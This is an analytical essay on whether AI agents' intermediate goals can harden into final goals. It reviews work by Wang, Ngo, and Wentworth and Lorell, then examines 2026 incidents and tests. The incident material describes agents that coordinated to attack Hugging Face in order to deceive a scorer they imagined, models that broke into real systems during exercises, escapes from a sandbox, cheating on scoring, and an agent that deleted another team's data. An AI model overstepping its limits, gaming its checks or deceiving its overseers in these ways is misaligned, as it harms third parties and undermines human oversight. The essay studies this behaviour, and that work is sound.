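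Wang gives two reasons for letting a derivative goal become independent of the goal it came from. A system with limited time and memory can't keep track of where every goal came from and check the whole history whenever it acts. A derivative goal is also often worth keeping because it may serve other goals, now or later. He adds that much of what people admire in one another comes from this process. People enjoy music and games for their own sake, whatever purpose these once served, and many of the best scientists and athletes love the activity itself. He concludes that goal alienation is inevitable in any truly intelligent system, and that banning it would amount to banning intelligence.

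This conclusion seems too strong for today's agents. A harness can put the user's task in front of the model at every step, and a note on why the agent adopted a goal takes one line of text. Wang considers letting a system derive only goals it can prove consistent with its original ones, and he is right that such a system could do very little. But a system could also derive goals freely and check now and then whether they still help, as people do when they cross off items on an old to-do list that no longer matter.

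Even so, the mechanism he describes could easily occur in an agent that relies on stored notes. Suppose a coding agent needs a second copy of a database while it moves some data, and writes "keep the backup database running" in its memory file. The move finishes, and a week later a new session reads the file. Because the agent left the move out of its note, it keeps paying for a database nobody needs, which may interfere with its new assignment. The caretaker agent's notes on the simulated island worked in much the same way, although its markers had never served a task.

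Keeping the database running would have become a final goal in one respect, since the agent still pursues it after the task has ended. But the agent assumes there is a reason for the database and has only forgotten what it is. If someone told it that the move was over, it would probably shut the database down. Deleting the note would also stop the behavior. An agent that kept the database running even after learning that the move was over would be much stranger.

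An agent's record of its own actions can have a similar effect within a single run. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their text, so a long record of pursuing an intermediate goal gives the model many examples to continue. Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that this contributes to goal drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents that hold to their goal under pressure often also drift when given the record of a weaker agent that drifted.

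These causes are comparatively easy to deal with, because people can read and edit an agent's notes. A developer could require each stored goal to come with its reason and an expiry date. The effects of training are harder to remove, because they are in the model's weights and can't simply be deleted like a line in a file.

Wang doesn't conclude that AI will get out of control, because every alienated goal still comes from an earlier goal together with a belief, and people can influence it through the system's experience as well as its instructions. Instructions alone aren't enough, which Wang thinks is a problem for proposals to make AI safe by giving it the right top-level goals, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

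### Goals that change under reflection

Ngo doubts that anyone can cleanly separate an agent's final goals from its intermediate ones. He argues that an agent can't create a new goal without giving it some weight of its own, just as a company can't hire employees without giving them some influence over its culture. The company hires people to serve its existing purposes, but after enough hiring, the employees partly determine those purposes.

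The comparison fits some human cases better than others. Many people work for decades at jobs they never come to love, and others love an activity the first time they try it, before it has been useful to them. It is also unclear why a computer would need to work this way. A route planner can break a journey into a hundred stages without any of them becoming a final goal. The comparison is more convincing for an agent that delegates parts of a large job to other agents, each with its own instructions and notes.

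Ngo's fuller account centres on value systematization, which he defines as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Scientists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of Einstein's. His main human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides the rest. Less dramatically, a child who wants to win games might grow into an adult who wants to achieve great things.

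He expects an AI system early in training to pick up a mixture of values that earned it reward. Some, such as honesty, would be values people approve of. Others, such as curiosity, getting access to more tools or stockpiling resources, would be values people approve of only sometimes or reward by mistake. The system's behaviour would be broadly acceptable at first, because the good values would limit the influence of the others. But if it came to see curiosity, tools and resources as examples of one broader value, that value might be to gain power over the world.

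Getting access to tools, previously a useful step, would then be an instance of what the system wanted most. Honesty might change in the opposite way, so that the system practised it only while it was useful. Ngo points out that the system's behaviour need not change when this happens, so people might see none of the three signs until the system had a chance to act on its new goal.

The reorganisation could also turn out well. In another of Ngo's examples, a system that values obedience and human morality comes to value doing what people would want under ideal conditions. Ngo also gives reasons to doubt that systematization would go very far. It trades simplicity against "conservatism", by which he means preserving the agent's existing values. People, for example, rarely feel any need to systematize their taste in food. He expects early general AI to be more conservative than people, because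 it will be less limited by memory and data than a human brain and so will have less need to simplify.

The change could come about through training, which tends to favour simple solutions that cover many cases, or through the system's own reasoning. To finish a long job, an agent has to keep asking whether each intermediate goal still serves the goal above it. A coding agent that does this will notice when it no longer needs the server, which makes it less likely to pursue intermediate goals pointlessly. But the agent can also ask why it is fixing the tests at all, and it might answer that the programmer asked it to. If it then asks why it does what programmers ask, its training may not supply a clear answer, and it could settle on one that its developers wouldn't like.

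One objection is that thinking about a goal doesn't usually make it go away. People who understand why they get thirsty, and even wish they didn't, still get thirsty. Developers have worked very hard to make models follow instructions, and this tendency might be just as hard to reason away. But hunger strikers refuse to eat even though they remain hungry. A model could similarly keep its tendency to follow instructions while acting on its own conclusion about what matters more, especially if it could write that conclusion down for later sessions.

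Redwood Research suggests a more specific trigger for reflection. If a model learned in training to want high scores, its goal has no obvious meaning when it does ordinary work that nobody is scoring, and it might start to wonder what to aim for. Redwood Research regards the outcome as unpredictable. This is only speculation about what a model would do, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model's motives in testing will last throughout deployment.

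### The case that intermediate goals are safer

In *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, John Wentworth and David Lorell take a more hopeful view of intermediate goals. They imagine someone who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. The baker doesn't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done. But the baker has no cocoa powder and has to go out for some. If the oven melts during the trip, or the eggs get smashed in the rush to the supermarket, there will be no cake. Fetching cocoa therefore has unstated limits that baking the cake doesn't have, because it must not ruin anything else the cake needs.

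There are more limits in a restaurant, where the cake is only one order and the chefs want the whole business to succeed. A chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he avoids wasting any ingredient. Each chef puts things back in predictable places because the others need to find the eggs. Many dishes require clean plates and counter space, so a chef who cares about the restaurant will keep them available for everyone, while someone who cared only about the cake might take all the plates.

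Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles corrigibility, a term in AI safety for an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. They propose building an agent with no final goals, only intermediate ones like the cocoa goal. It would avoid interfering with anything that a wide range of other goals might require, and keep its own activities visible and predictable.

Max Harms, who posts online as Raelifin, objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, such a chef might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. Harms predicted that an agent with only intermediate goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost anything. Wentworth replied that the agent would do this only where it didn't interfere with others' plans, and would leave the results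 for them to use. Harms later found the idea more interesting, but still suspected that an agent bound by such limits would either find ways around them or be unable to do much.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument doesn't show that intermediate goals will stay intermediate. The baker takes care not to damage the oven while getting cocoa only because the cocoa is for a cake. Someone who had come to want cocoa for its own sake wouldn't mind if the oven melted. Likewise, a coding agent that wants server access in order to fix the tests has a reason not to crash the server, lock out the programmer or use up the budget, but it loses that reason if it comes to want access for its own sake. So if Wentworth and Lorell are right about what makes intermediate goals safe, turning one into a final goal is worse than it might first appear.

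The exception would be an agent that kept the limits after losing the goal that produced them. They hope to build roughly this kind of agent, and they suggest training a system to work on shared goals with many copies of itself, or with other systems, in a varied environment. That might teach it to leave plates for the other chefs. Harms doubts that it would then do the same for strangers who want something else, and the restaurant example can't settle the question.

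## Whether today's agents pursue intermediate goals beyond their purpose

If current agents knowingly keep pursuing intermediate goals that no longer help their task, interfere with it or outlast it, people aren't the only source of their final goals. This matters to whether AI systems "must" be given their tasks by people, in the sense that they cannot do otherwise. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside companies' systems during exercises that didn't call for it. On the available evidence, most of these agents were still trying to complete the exercise.

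### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another.

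OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Agents were told that getting the flag any other way would count as a failure. But according to ExploitGym's creators, 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which left many agents with a task they could not complete.

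The agents were supposed to work separately. On July 8, some of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for others, and about 1,200 agents eventually joined in. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way.

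OpenAI had not set up any such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they imagined, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that scorer worked. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when it began.

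METR had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
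| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the agents, the main reason was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these labels, and METR did not have time to check them in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The other, an internal research model, accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved.

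### Whether the agents' goal had come loose

The agents adopted the intermediate goal of learning how the scorer worked in order to pass. There are some reasons to think that this goal, or the related goal of helping the group, had become more than a means of passing.

The agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). Another reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. But an agent that breaks a rule to get a good score is still pursuing the score, and has only put it ahead of the rule.

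The agents were also often vague about how the attack would help. The one that became a leading coordinator reasoned that even if its search for useful records failed, it might find something new that would help the "broader ecosystem". This sounds a little like collecting information for its own sake, though a person stuck on a problem may also look through an archive without knowing what they hope to find.

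The best evidence is that some agents sacrificed their own runs to help the group. They ran experiments on themselves that could reveal something about the scoring but would probably make them fail. In some cases, the results would reach the message board only after the agent had submitted its work and stopped running, so the agent itself could not use them. One agent could still do a great deal of work before its run ended, and it worried about forfeiting its chance to pass, but it eventually agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

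How much this shows depends on what the agents thought they were giving up. Suppose an agent believes it has a probability $p$ of passing if it carries on, and that sacrificing its run would lead to $n$ extra passes among the other agents. If it values another agent's pass at a fraction $w$ of its own, the sacrifice is worthwhile when

$$wn > p.$$

If $n$ is 100, $w$ must be greater than 0.005 when the agent has an even chance of passing, but only greater than 0.00001 when its chance is one in a thousand. An agent that expects its own run to fail might therefore volunteer even if it hardly cares about the others.

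Many volunteers thought they had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. They also told reluctant agents that they had nothing to lose because the scorer would disqualify them for having already seen the flag. This was false, but the agents believed it. Their sacrifices are good evidence that they gave some weight to the success of others, but not that they gave it much.

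An agent that did expect to pass behaved differently. It had thought of collecting information from the scorer after submission, and had prepared an experiment to do this on its own run. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20 per cent of failing the task, so it removed it. An agent that wanted the information for its own sake would presumably have run the experiment.

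Agents also seem to have lost interest in Hugging Face when it proved unhelpful. One of the main organisers on the message board had hoped the company's systems might be connected to the practice programs. Other agents looked for a connection and found none, and the organiser appears to have dropped the idea. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have stopped only because its run finished.

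Even the agents' helpfulness can be explained without a new final goal. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. They may also have treated requests on the message board as instructions, in which case the agents were giving one another tasks. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so its investigation did not establish which explanation is right.

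Nobody withdrew the agents' tasks during the attack, so the incident is not evidence of whether the agents would have continued without them. Many of the runs ended at the same time early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, one decided to wait for the service to recover and another told the group that its access no longer worked.

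The evidence fits agents that were still pursuing a passing score but were wrong about how to get one. This is not very reassuring, because an ordinary goal and a false belief were enough to lead to an attack on a real company.

### Whether any agent turned to a person

METR also searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting people to the hacking or cheating. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user", and did not look for a way to reach someone.

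The search was for agents reporting misconduct. An agent could also have asked a person whether its task was impossible or how the scoring worked, and a truthful answer to either question might have ended its interest in Hugging Face. METR doesn't report a separate search for such questions.

Some agents posted their doubts on the message board instead. One could email the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents for their consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The agents could therefore ask for permission and accept a refusal, but they asked one another rather than a person.

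### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its own models had broken into real systems. These also happened during hacking exercises in which an agent had to find a flag. The agents were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it available. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours, and each agent worked alone.

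Anthropic found two recurring problems, recklessness and biased reasoning. The models were willing to cause harm to solve the exercise, and they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task. The company was judging its own products, but it released the transcript that worried it most and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

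That transcript is from Claude Mythos 5, and it contains a long chain of intermediate goals. The model was trying to publish a malicious software package for its fictional target to install. Publishing required an account, the account required an email address, and the email providers the model tried required a phone number. The model looked for a way to pay for one, including by searching for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider, opened the account and published the package, which 15 real systems installed.

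The AI model searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and it stopped looking once it had an email address without one. The search alone resembles the resource-gathering that Bostrom and Omohundro predicted, but a model that had come to pursue money for its own sake would have had a reason to keep looking.

During an exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the exercise was now impossible, and used a command to abandon it. The command didn't work because of a fault in the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and in between it broke into a system belonging to someone else. It kept going largely because it had no working way to quit, though someone who saw only the break-in might think it was unusually determined.

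The third case involved an internal research model whose target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, reached the internet, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the internet built for the exercise. It attacked several unrelated systems before recognising the name of a real company and stopping. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

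Anthropic then added an instruction allowing the model to end the exercise without penalty if a failure in the environment had made it impossible. In replays from the point where the target disappeared, the model ended the exercise within four turns every time. This is close to a test of what an agent does when someone withdraws its task, and the model did not keep pursuing its intermediate goals. In replays from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it ended the exercise within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time.

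In the remaining incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with a nearly identical name. It realised the company was real but assumed the organisers had included it in the exercise. Unlike many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it mostly believed it had permission.

### Controlled tests

Incidents come to light because something went wrong, so they can't show how often agents behave this way. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on 21 models in simulated workplaces where nobody asked for anything harmful. In one example, an AI system is summarising patient records at an overwhelmed hospital, and staff are impatient for the next summary. The system can keep working through the records itself or send them to a faster outside service, which would expose private data.

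Every scenario offered at least one acceptable way to deal with the problem and a tempting bad one. AI models wrote and checked the 1,396 scenarios in the smaller of the two sets. An agent could make up to ten tool calls, and another model then judged whether the agent had taken the risky action. On average, agents took the risky action in 20.9 per cent of scenarios and at least considered it in 24.8 per cent. Human reviewers checked 60 runs and agreed with the judge about risky actions 95 per cent of the time.

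The researchers built each scenario around a possible motive. Agents misbehaved most often, in 26.0 per cent of cases, when they could save effort by taking a shortcut. They misbehaved in 15.8 per cent of the scenarios about resisting shutdown or restrictions. A scenario's intended motive doesn't establish why an agent acted as it did. An agent that exposes data in a shutdown scenario may be trying to avoid being shut down, or it may just be careless with data.

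Chen and colleagues also read 20 of the bad runs. In 16, the agent recognised the competing considerations but put something like speed or convenience ahead of safety. In two, it misunderstood what it had permission to do. In the other two, it persistently chose risky tools that the task didn't require. These last two runs come closest to showing an agent pursuing an intermediate goal beyond its purpose, although a bad habit of choosing certain tools would produce the same behaviour.

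The test is better evidence of poor priorities than of new final goals. To find out whether an agent pursues an intermediate goal beyond its purpose, the researchers would have had to make the risky action useless partway through a run and see whether the agent still took it. Most runs were also short, whereas the agents in the real incidents worked for many hours.

Agents may drift from their goals over long runs, as in Arike and colleagues' study. In replays with Mythos 5, Anthropic measured a similar effect by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, 55 per cent with one turn of its own activity in between, 45 per cent with two and 40 per cent with three.

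This "momentum effect", as Anthropic calls it, differs from a loose goal, though the two are easy to confuse. The model often kept doing something after receiving an instruction that ruled it out, but it nearly always obeyed the most recent reminder. A strong attachment to the activity should have made it resist that reminder too. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it examined in depth.

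### Long-term power-seeking

If an agent came to value access or resources for their own sake, it might pursue them across many tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of these companies had observed long-term power-seeking goals in production or training, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), an online summary of METR's findings. Agents did act against people's wishes in some toy scenarios, which the report attributed to the scenarios' artificial incentives.

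A second summary, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), states that at least 16 per cent of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, and that 25 of 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception. These figures fit the later incidents, in which agents did a great deal to succeed at a task but showed no clear sign of pursuing a goal beyond it.

The negative finding has limits. METR acknowledged that the companies' monitoring had gaps, that their detection methods might work only on the cases they were developed for, and that no standard way existed to interpret ambiguous behaviour. The assessment also ended in mid-March, months before the Hugging Face attack.

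In that attack, 66 of the 100 agents that METR classified sought shared infrastructure or credentials. This was a kind of power-seeking, as instrumental convergence predicts. But the agents sought access over a few days and mostly to pass, so it remained an intermediate goal.

### Why it is hard to infer a goal from behaviour

What an agent does depends on both what it wants and what it believes. In a simple model, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

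$$\sum_s b(s)\,U(s,a),$$

where $b(s)$ is the probability it gives to the world being in state $s$, and $U(s,a)$ is how well the action would serve its goal in that state. An observer sees only the action, and many combinations of $b$ and $U$ would produce the same one.

For example, the Hugging Face agents had the correct flag but didn't submit it because they believed in a check that didn't exist. They still cared a lot about passing, but someone who knew that OpenAI would have accepted the flag, and hadn't read the agents' reasoning, might conclude that they didn't.

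Arghal and colleagues tested a language model in mazes containing a useless key, which it sometimes picked up. Three quarters of the model's wrong moves in those mazes were towards the key. In another test, the model could take either of two equally short routes, one with a key on it. It picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time, and it reached the exit slightly less often than in an identical maze without a key (71.4 against 75.5 per cent). The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

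They then trained a probe, a small program that estimates what a model represents from its internal activity, to reconstruct the model's own map of ordinary mazes without keys. The probe identified only about 70 per cent of squares correctly. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. More than half of the model's apparent lapses might therefore have come from errors in its map.

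The average covers a wide range, from 37.4 per cent in the most maze-like layouts to 88.4 per cent in some of the more open ones. It is also unclear whether the model used the map that the probe found. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity one layer at a time, its moves didn't change.

Asking an agent about its goals is simpler but not very reliable. Anthropic interrupted its internal research model 300 times to ask whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no 225 times but continued the task in 210 of those cases, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing its plan. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13 per cent of the time when asked normally, and 27 per cent when told that nobody monitoring the run would read its answer.

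Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the translation indicated that they were real. This may mean the model had doubts it didn't express, but such tools can produce false translations, and Anthropic treated the result as weak evidence.

### Separating a loose goal from a mistaken belief

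A more direct approach is to correct the agent's belief and see what it does. Only a loose goal should survive the correction.

Anthropic did something like this by editing transcripts and rerunning its models from the edited point. When it added clearer signs that the internet was real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package, the share of replays in which the model said the internet was real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model still went ahead about 45 per cent of the time, much as before. When it was told unambiguously that it had reached a live system on the public internet, it never published the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it searched for a simulated way to do so. An agent would behave this way if it still wanted to solve the exercise and had no separate desire to attack real systems.

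A correction works only if it addresses the belief that led to the action. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, so further proof of this made almost no difference: it took action against the company in about 69 per cent of unedited replays and 67 per cent with the proof. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions were read-only. An explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

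For the Hugging Face attack, the important belief was about the scorer. Researchers could recreate the situation in a sealed environment, with impossible tasks, a message board and a simulated outside company. Just before an agent joined the attack, they could tell it truthfully that the scorer checks only whether the flag is correct. They would also need to vary the agents' prospects and the needs of the group, since some agents seemed to care about helping others. Three kinds of agent should then respond differently:

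| What the researchers change | Agent that wants to pass | Agent that wants the group to pass | Agent that wants information about the scorer for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| They explain that the scorer checks only the flag | Submits the flag | Tells the others, then submits | Keeps investigating |
| They add that every other agent has already passed | Submits the flag | Submits the flag | Keeps investigating |
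| They give it a good chance of passing, then another agent asks it to sacrifice its run | Refuses | Agrees if enough others would benefit | Agrees only if it would see the results |

The correction should be a statement of fact, not an order to stop, because an agent might obey an order while still wanting to continue, which would hide a loose goal. The researchers should also check that the agent believes the correction, by reading its reasoning and, if possible, using probes. Otherwise an agent that suspected a trick would look like one with a loose goal. Giving the correction several turns early in some runs would show how much of any remaining activity was momentum.

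OpenAI has deactivated the research model behind most of the attack, and METR could not query it even during the investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents, is publicly available, so researchers could start with that.

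## Whether there is a capability threshold

"Capability threshold" can mean either a tipping point or a policy threshold. A tipping point is a level of ability past which AI systems start to behave differently, for example by pursuing final goals of their own. A policy threshold is a level at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Tipping points matter to whether AI systems "must" get their goals from people in the sense that they can't get them any other way, because even if that is true today, it could stop being true as systems improve. Policy thresholds are about what people should allow, and a developer can set one at any level, whether or not behaviour changes there.

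### Abilities that might change behaviour

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes an imaginary future system with most of the abilities people propose as tipping points. It works for weeks without supervision, its copies share a large memory, it understands its own situation, and it does AI research for the company that built it.

Long plans might matter because some intermediate goals only pay off late. Suppose that getting access to a second server takes an agent two hours and then saves a tenth of the remaining work. On a job with $T$ hours left, the access is worth getting only if

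$$0.1\,T > 2,$$

which means more than 20 hours. An agent that plans 8 hours ahead would never bother, while one that plans 27 hours ahead would, even if both had exactly the same goal. A smooth improvement in planning can therefore produce an abrupt change in behaviour. But each resource has its own break-even point, so someone who averaged over many different jobs would see agents acquire things gradually more often.

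Lasting memory could let a goal survive from one session to the next, as the compass markers did on the simulated island. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats this as a separate risk and includes tests of how agents change as they add to their own memories and tools. An agent could pick up a lasting goal this way without any change to its model, and testing the model before release would then not reveal a threshold.

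Knowledge of its own situation might change what a system learns from training. Kokotajlo argues that a system that knows it is in training will get the best scores by trying to get good scores, whatever its written instructions say. Whenever the instructions and the score conflict, training would favour the score. He also offers the reply that accurate grading might make such conflicts rare. His list of goals that a very capable system could end up with includes the ones its developers wrote down, so he doesn't think self-knowledge settles which goals such a system will have.

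He also discusses "if-else compromises", in which a system pursues one goal in some circumstances and a different goal in others. If such a system got wider access to a company's computers, its behaviour might suddenly change. People would probably think it had crossed a capability threshold, although its abilities had not changed.

Finally, a system that could alter itself might escape a form of control that Covrigaru and Lindsay thought important, other people's ability to rewrite it. AI systems already help to build their successors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI research by AI probably explained most of the speed-up. However, METR thought it unlikely that Claude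 Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026, could fully automate this research. Improving the next model because a company asked for it is also very different from choosing that model's goals.

### How much work one instruction covers

Time horizons are the best-known measure of how long agents can work alone. On the definition in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which the agent should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR times people on a large set of tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. A curve of this kind is

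$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $H$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons had been about an hour in March 2025, and were doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continued, they would reach a working month of 167 hours after

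$$3.6 \times \log_2\frac{167}{27} \approx 9.5$$

months, or in early September 2027.

In March 2025, someone delegating a month of work to an AI agent would have had to divide it into about 167 one-hour tasks, and could have changed direction after any of them. An agent with a 167-hour horizon could be given the whole month's work in one instruction. It would still be externally tasked, but it would make many decisions that the person used to make through the other 166 instructions. It would have far more intermediate goals per instruction, and more time in which one of them could go wrong, but that wouldn't show that any of them had become final goals.

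It also wouldn't mean that people could safely leave. An agent fails half of the tasks that are as long as its 50 per cent horizon. If $\beta$ were 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 6.8 hours, and at least 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes.

The trend seems fairly solid, but the horizon estimates in hours seem less so. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if the human times were systematically off by about as much as one person differs from another, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An error that large in the 27-hour figure would shift the date when the horizon reaches a working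 month by about 4.3 months either way, putting it between 5 and 14 months away.

A more serious objection is that real work differs from test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style projections with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, all at an 80 per cent success rate. Naam extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models of September 2026, and says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing like with like reduces the ratios to 33 and 41, which are still very large. Part of the remaining gap could come from assignments that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses.

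OpenAI's figures are more favourable. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps two or three hours on this work, which is well below 27 hours but rising quickly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual jobs from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

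Agents do worst where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Deciding which goals are worth having also takes judgement, and no automatic check exists for it. A system could therefore have a time horizon of a month on coding tasks and still be poor at choosing its own goals.

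Time horizons are also a bad way to tell whether AI ability increases suddenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving series of models would appear to jump when it reached the easier range. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units like degrees Celsius. If so, nobody can say whether a new model was a large or small advance. Hours of work can still sensibly measure how much one instruction covers, but not how much more capable a system has become.

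### Signs that behaviour changes with capability

On the island where Cloos and colleagues left agents without a task, more capable models did more. The researchers ran thirteen agents on each of two smaller Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, for ten hours and compared them with the thirteen Opus 4.7 agents over their first ten hours. An AI judge read one run from each model at a time, without seeing the models' names, and scored every episode of play from 0 to 100 on four features, such as following self-made rules. Total scores rose about fivefold from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7.

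This is the clearest evidence that more capable agents generate more goals for themselves. But the scores add up over episodes, so an agent that plays more often gets a higher total even if its episodes are no more inventive. Opus 4.7 is also a later model than the other two and was trained differently. The GPT-5.5 agents ran on one of OpenAI's leading models but played much less than the Opus agents, so high general ability isn't enough to produce this behaviour.

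Agents have also broken rules more often as they improved, at least within one series of models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated hacking exercises and counted how often models attacked targets outside the exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In some runs, it invented identities to deceive software developers. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt. People had assigned the exercise, so the result shows how far the model went to complete a task but doesn't show that it had a goal of its own.

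### Evidence against a simple link

In several tests, the newest models are among the least likely to overstep, which is the opposite of what we would expect if greater capability made agents overstep. Anthropic put its models in a sandbox, a restricted environment, that it had deliberately weakened to leave some ways out. It then counted how often they used files or login credentials from outside the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, its successor Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, and Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent.

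The company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary jobs. It counts an agent as cheating if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. The following figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal's article are averages over 25 scenarios.

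| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

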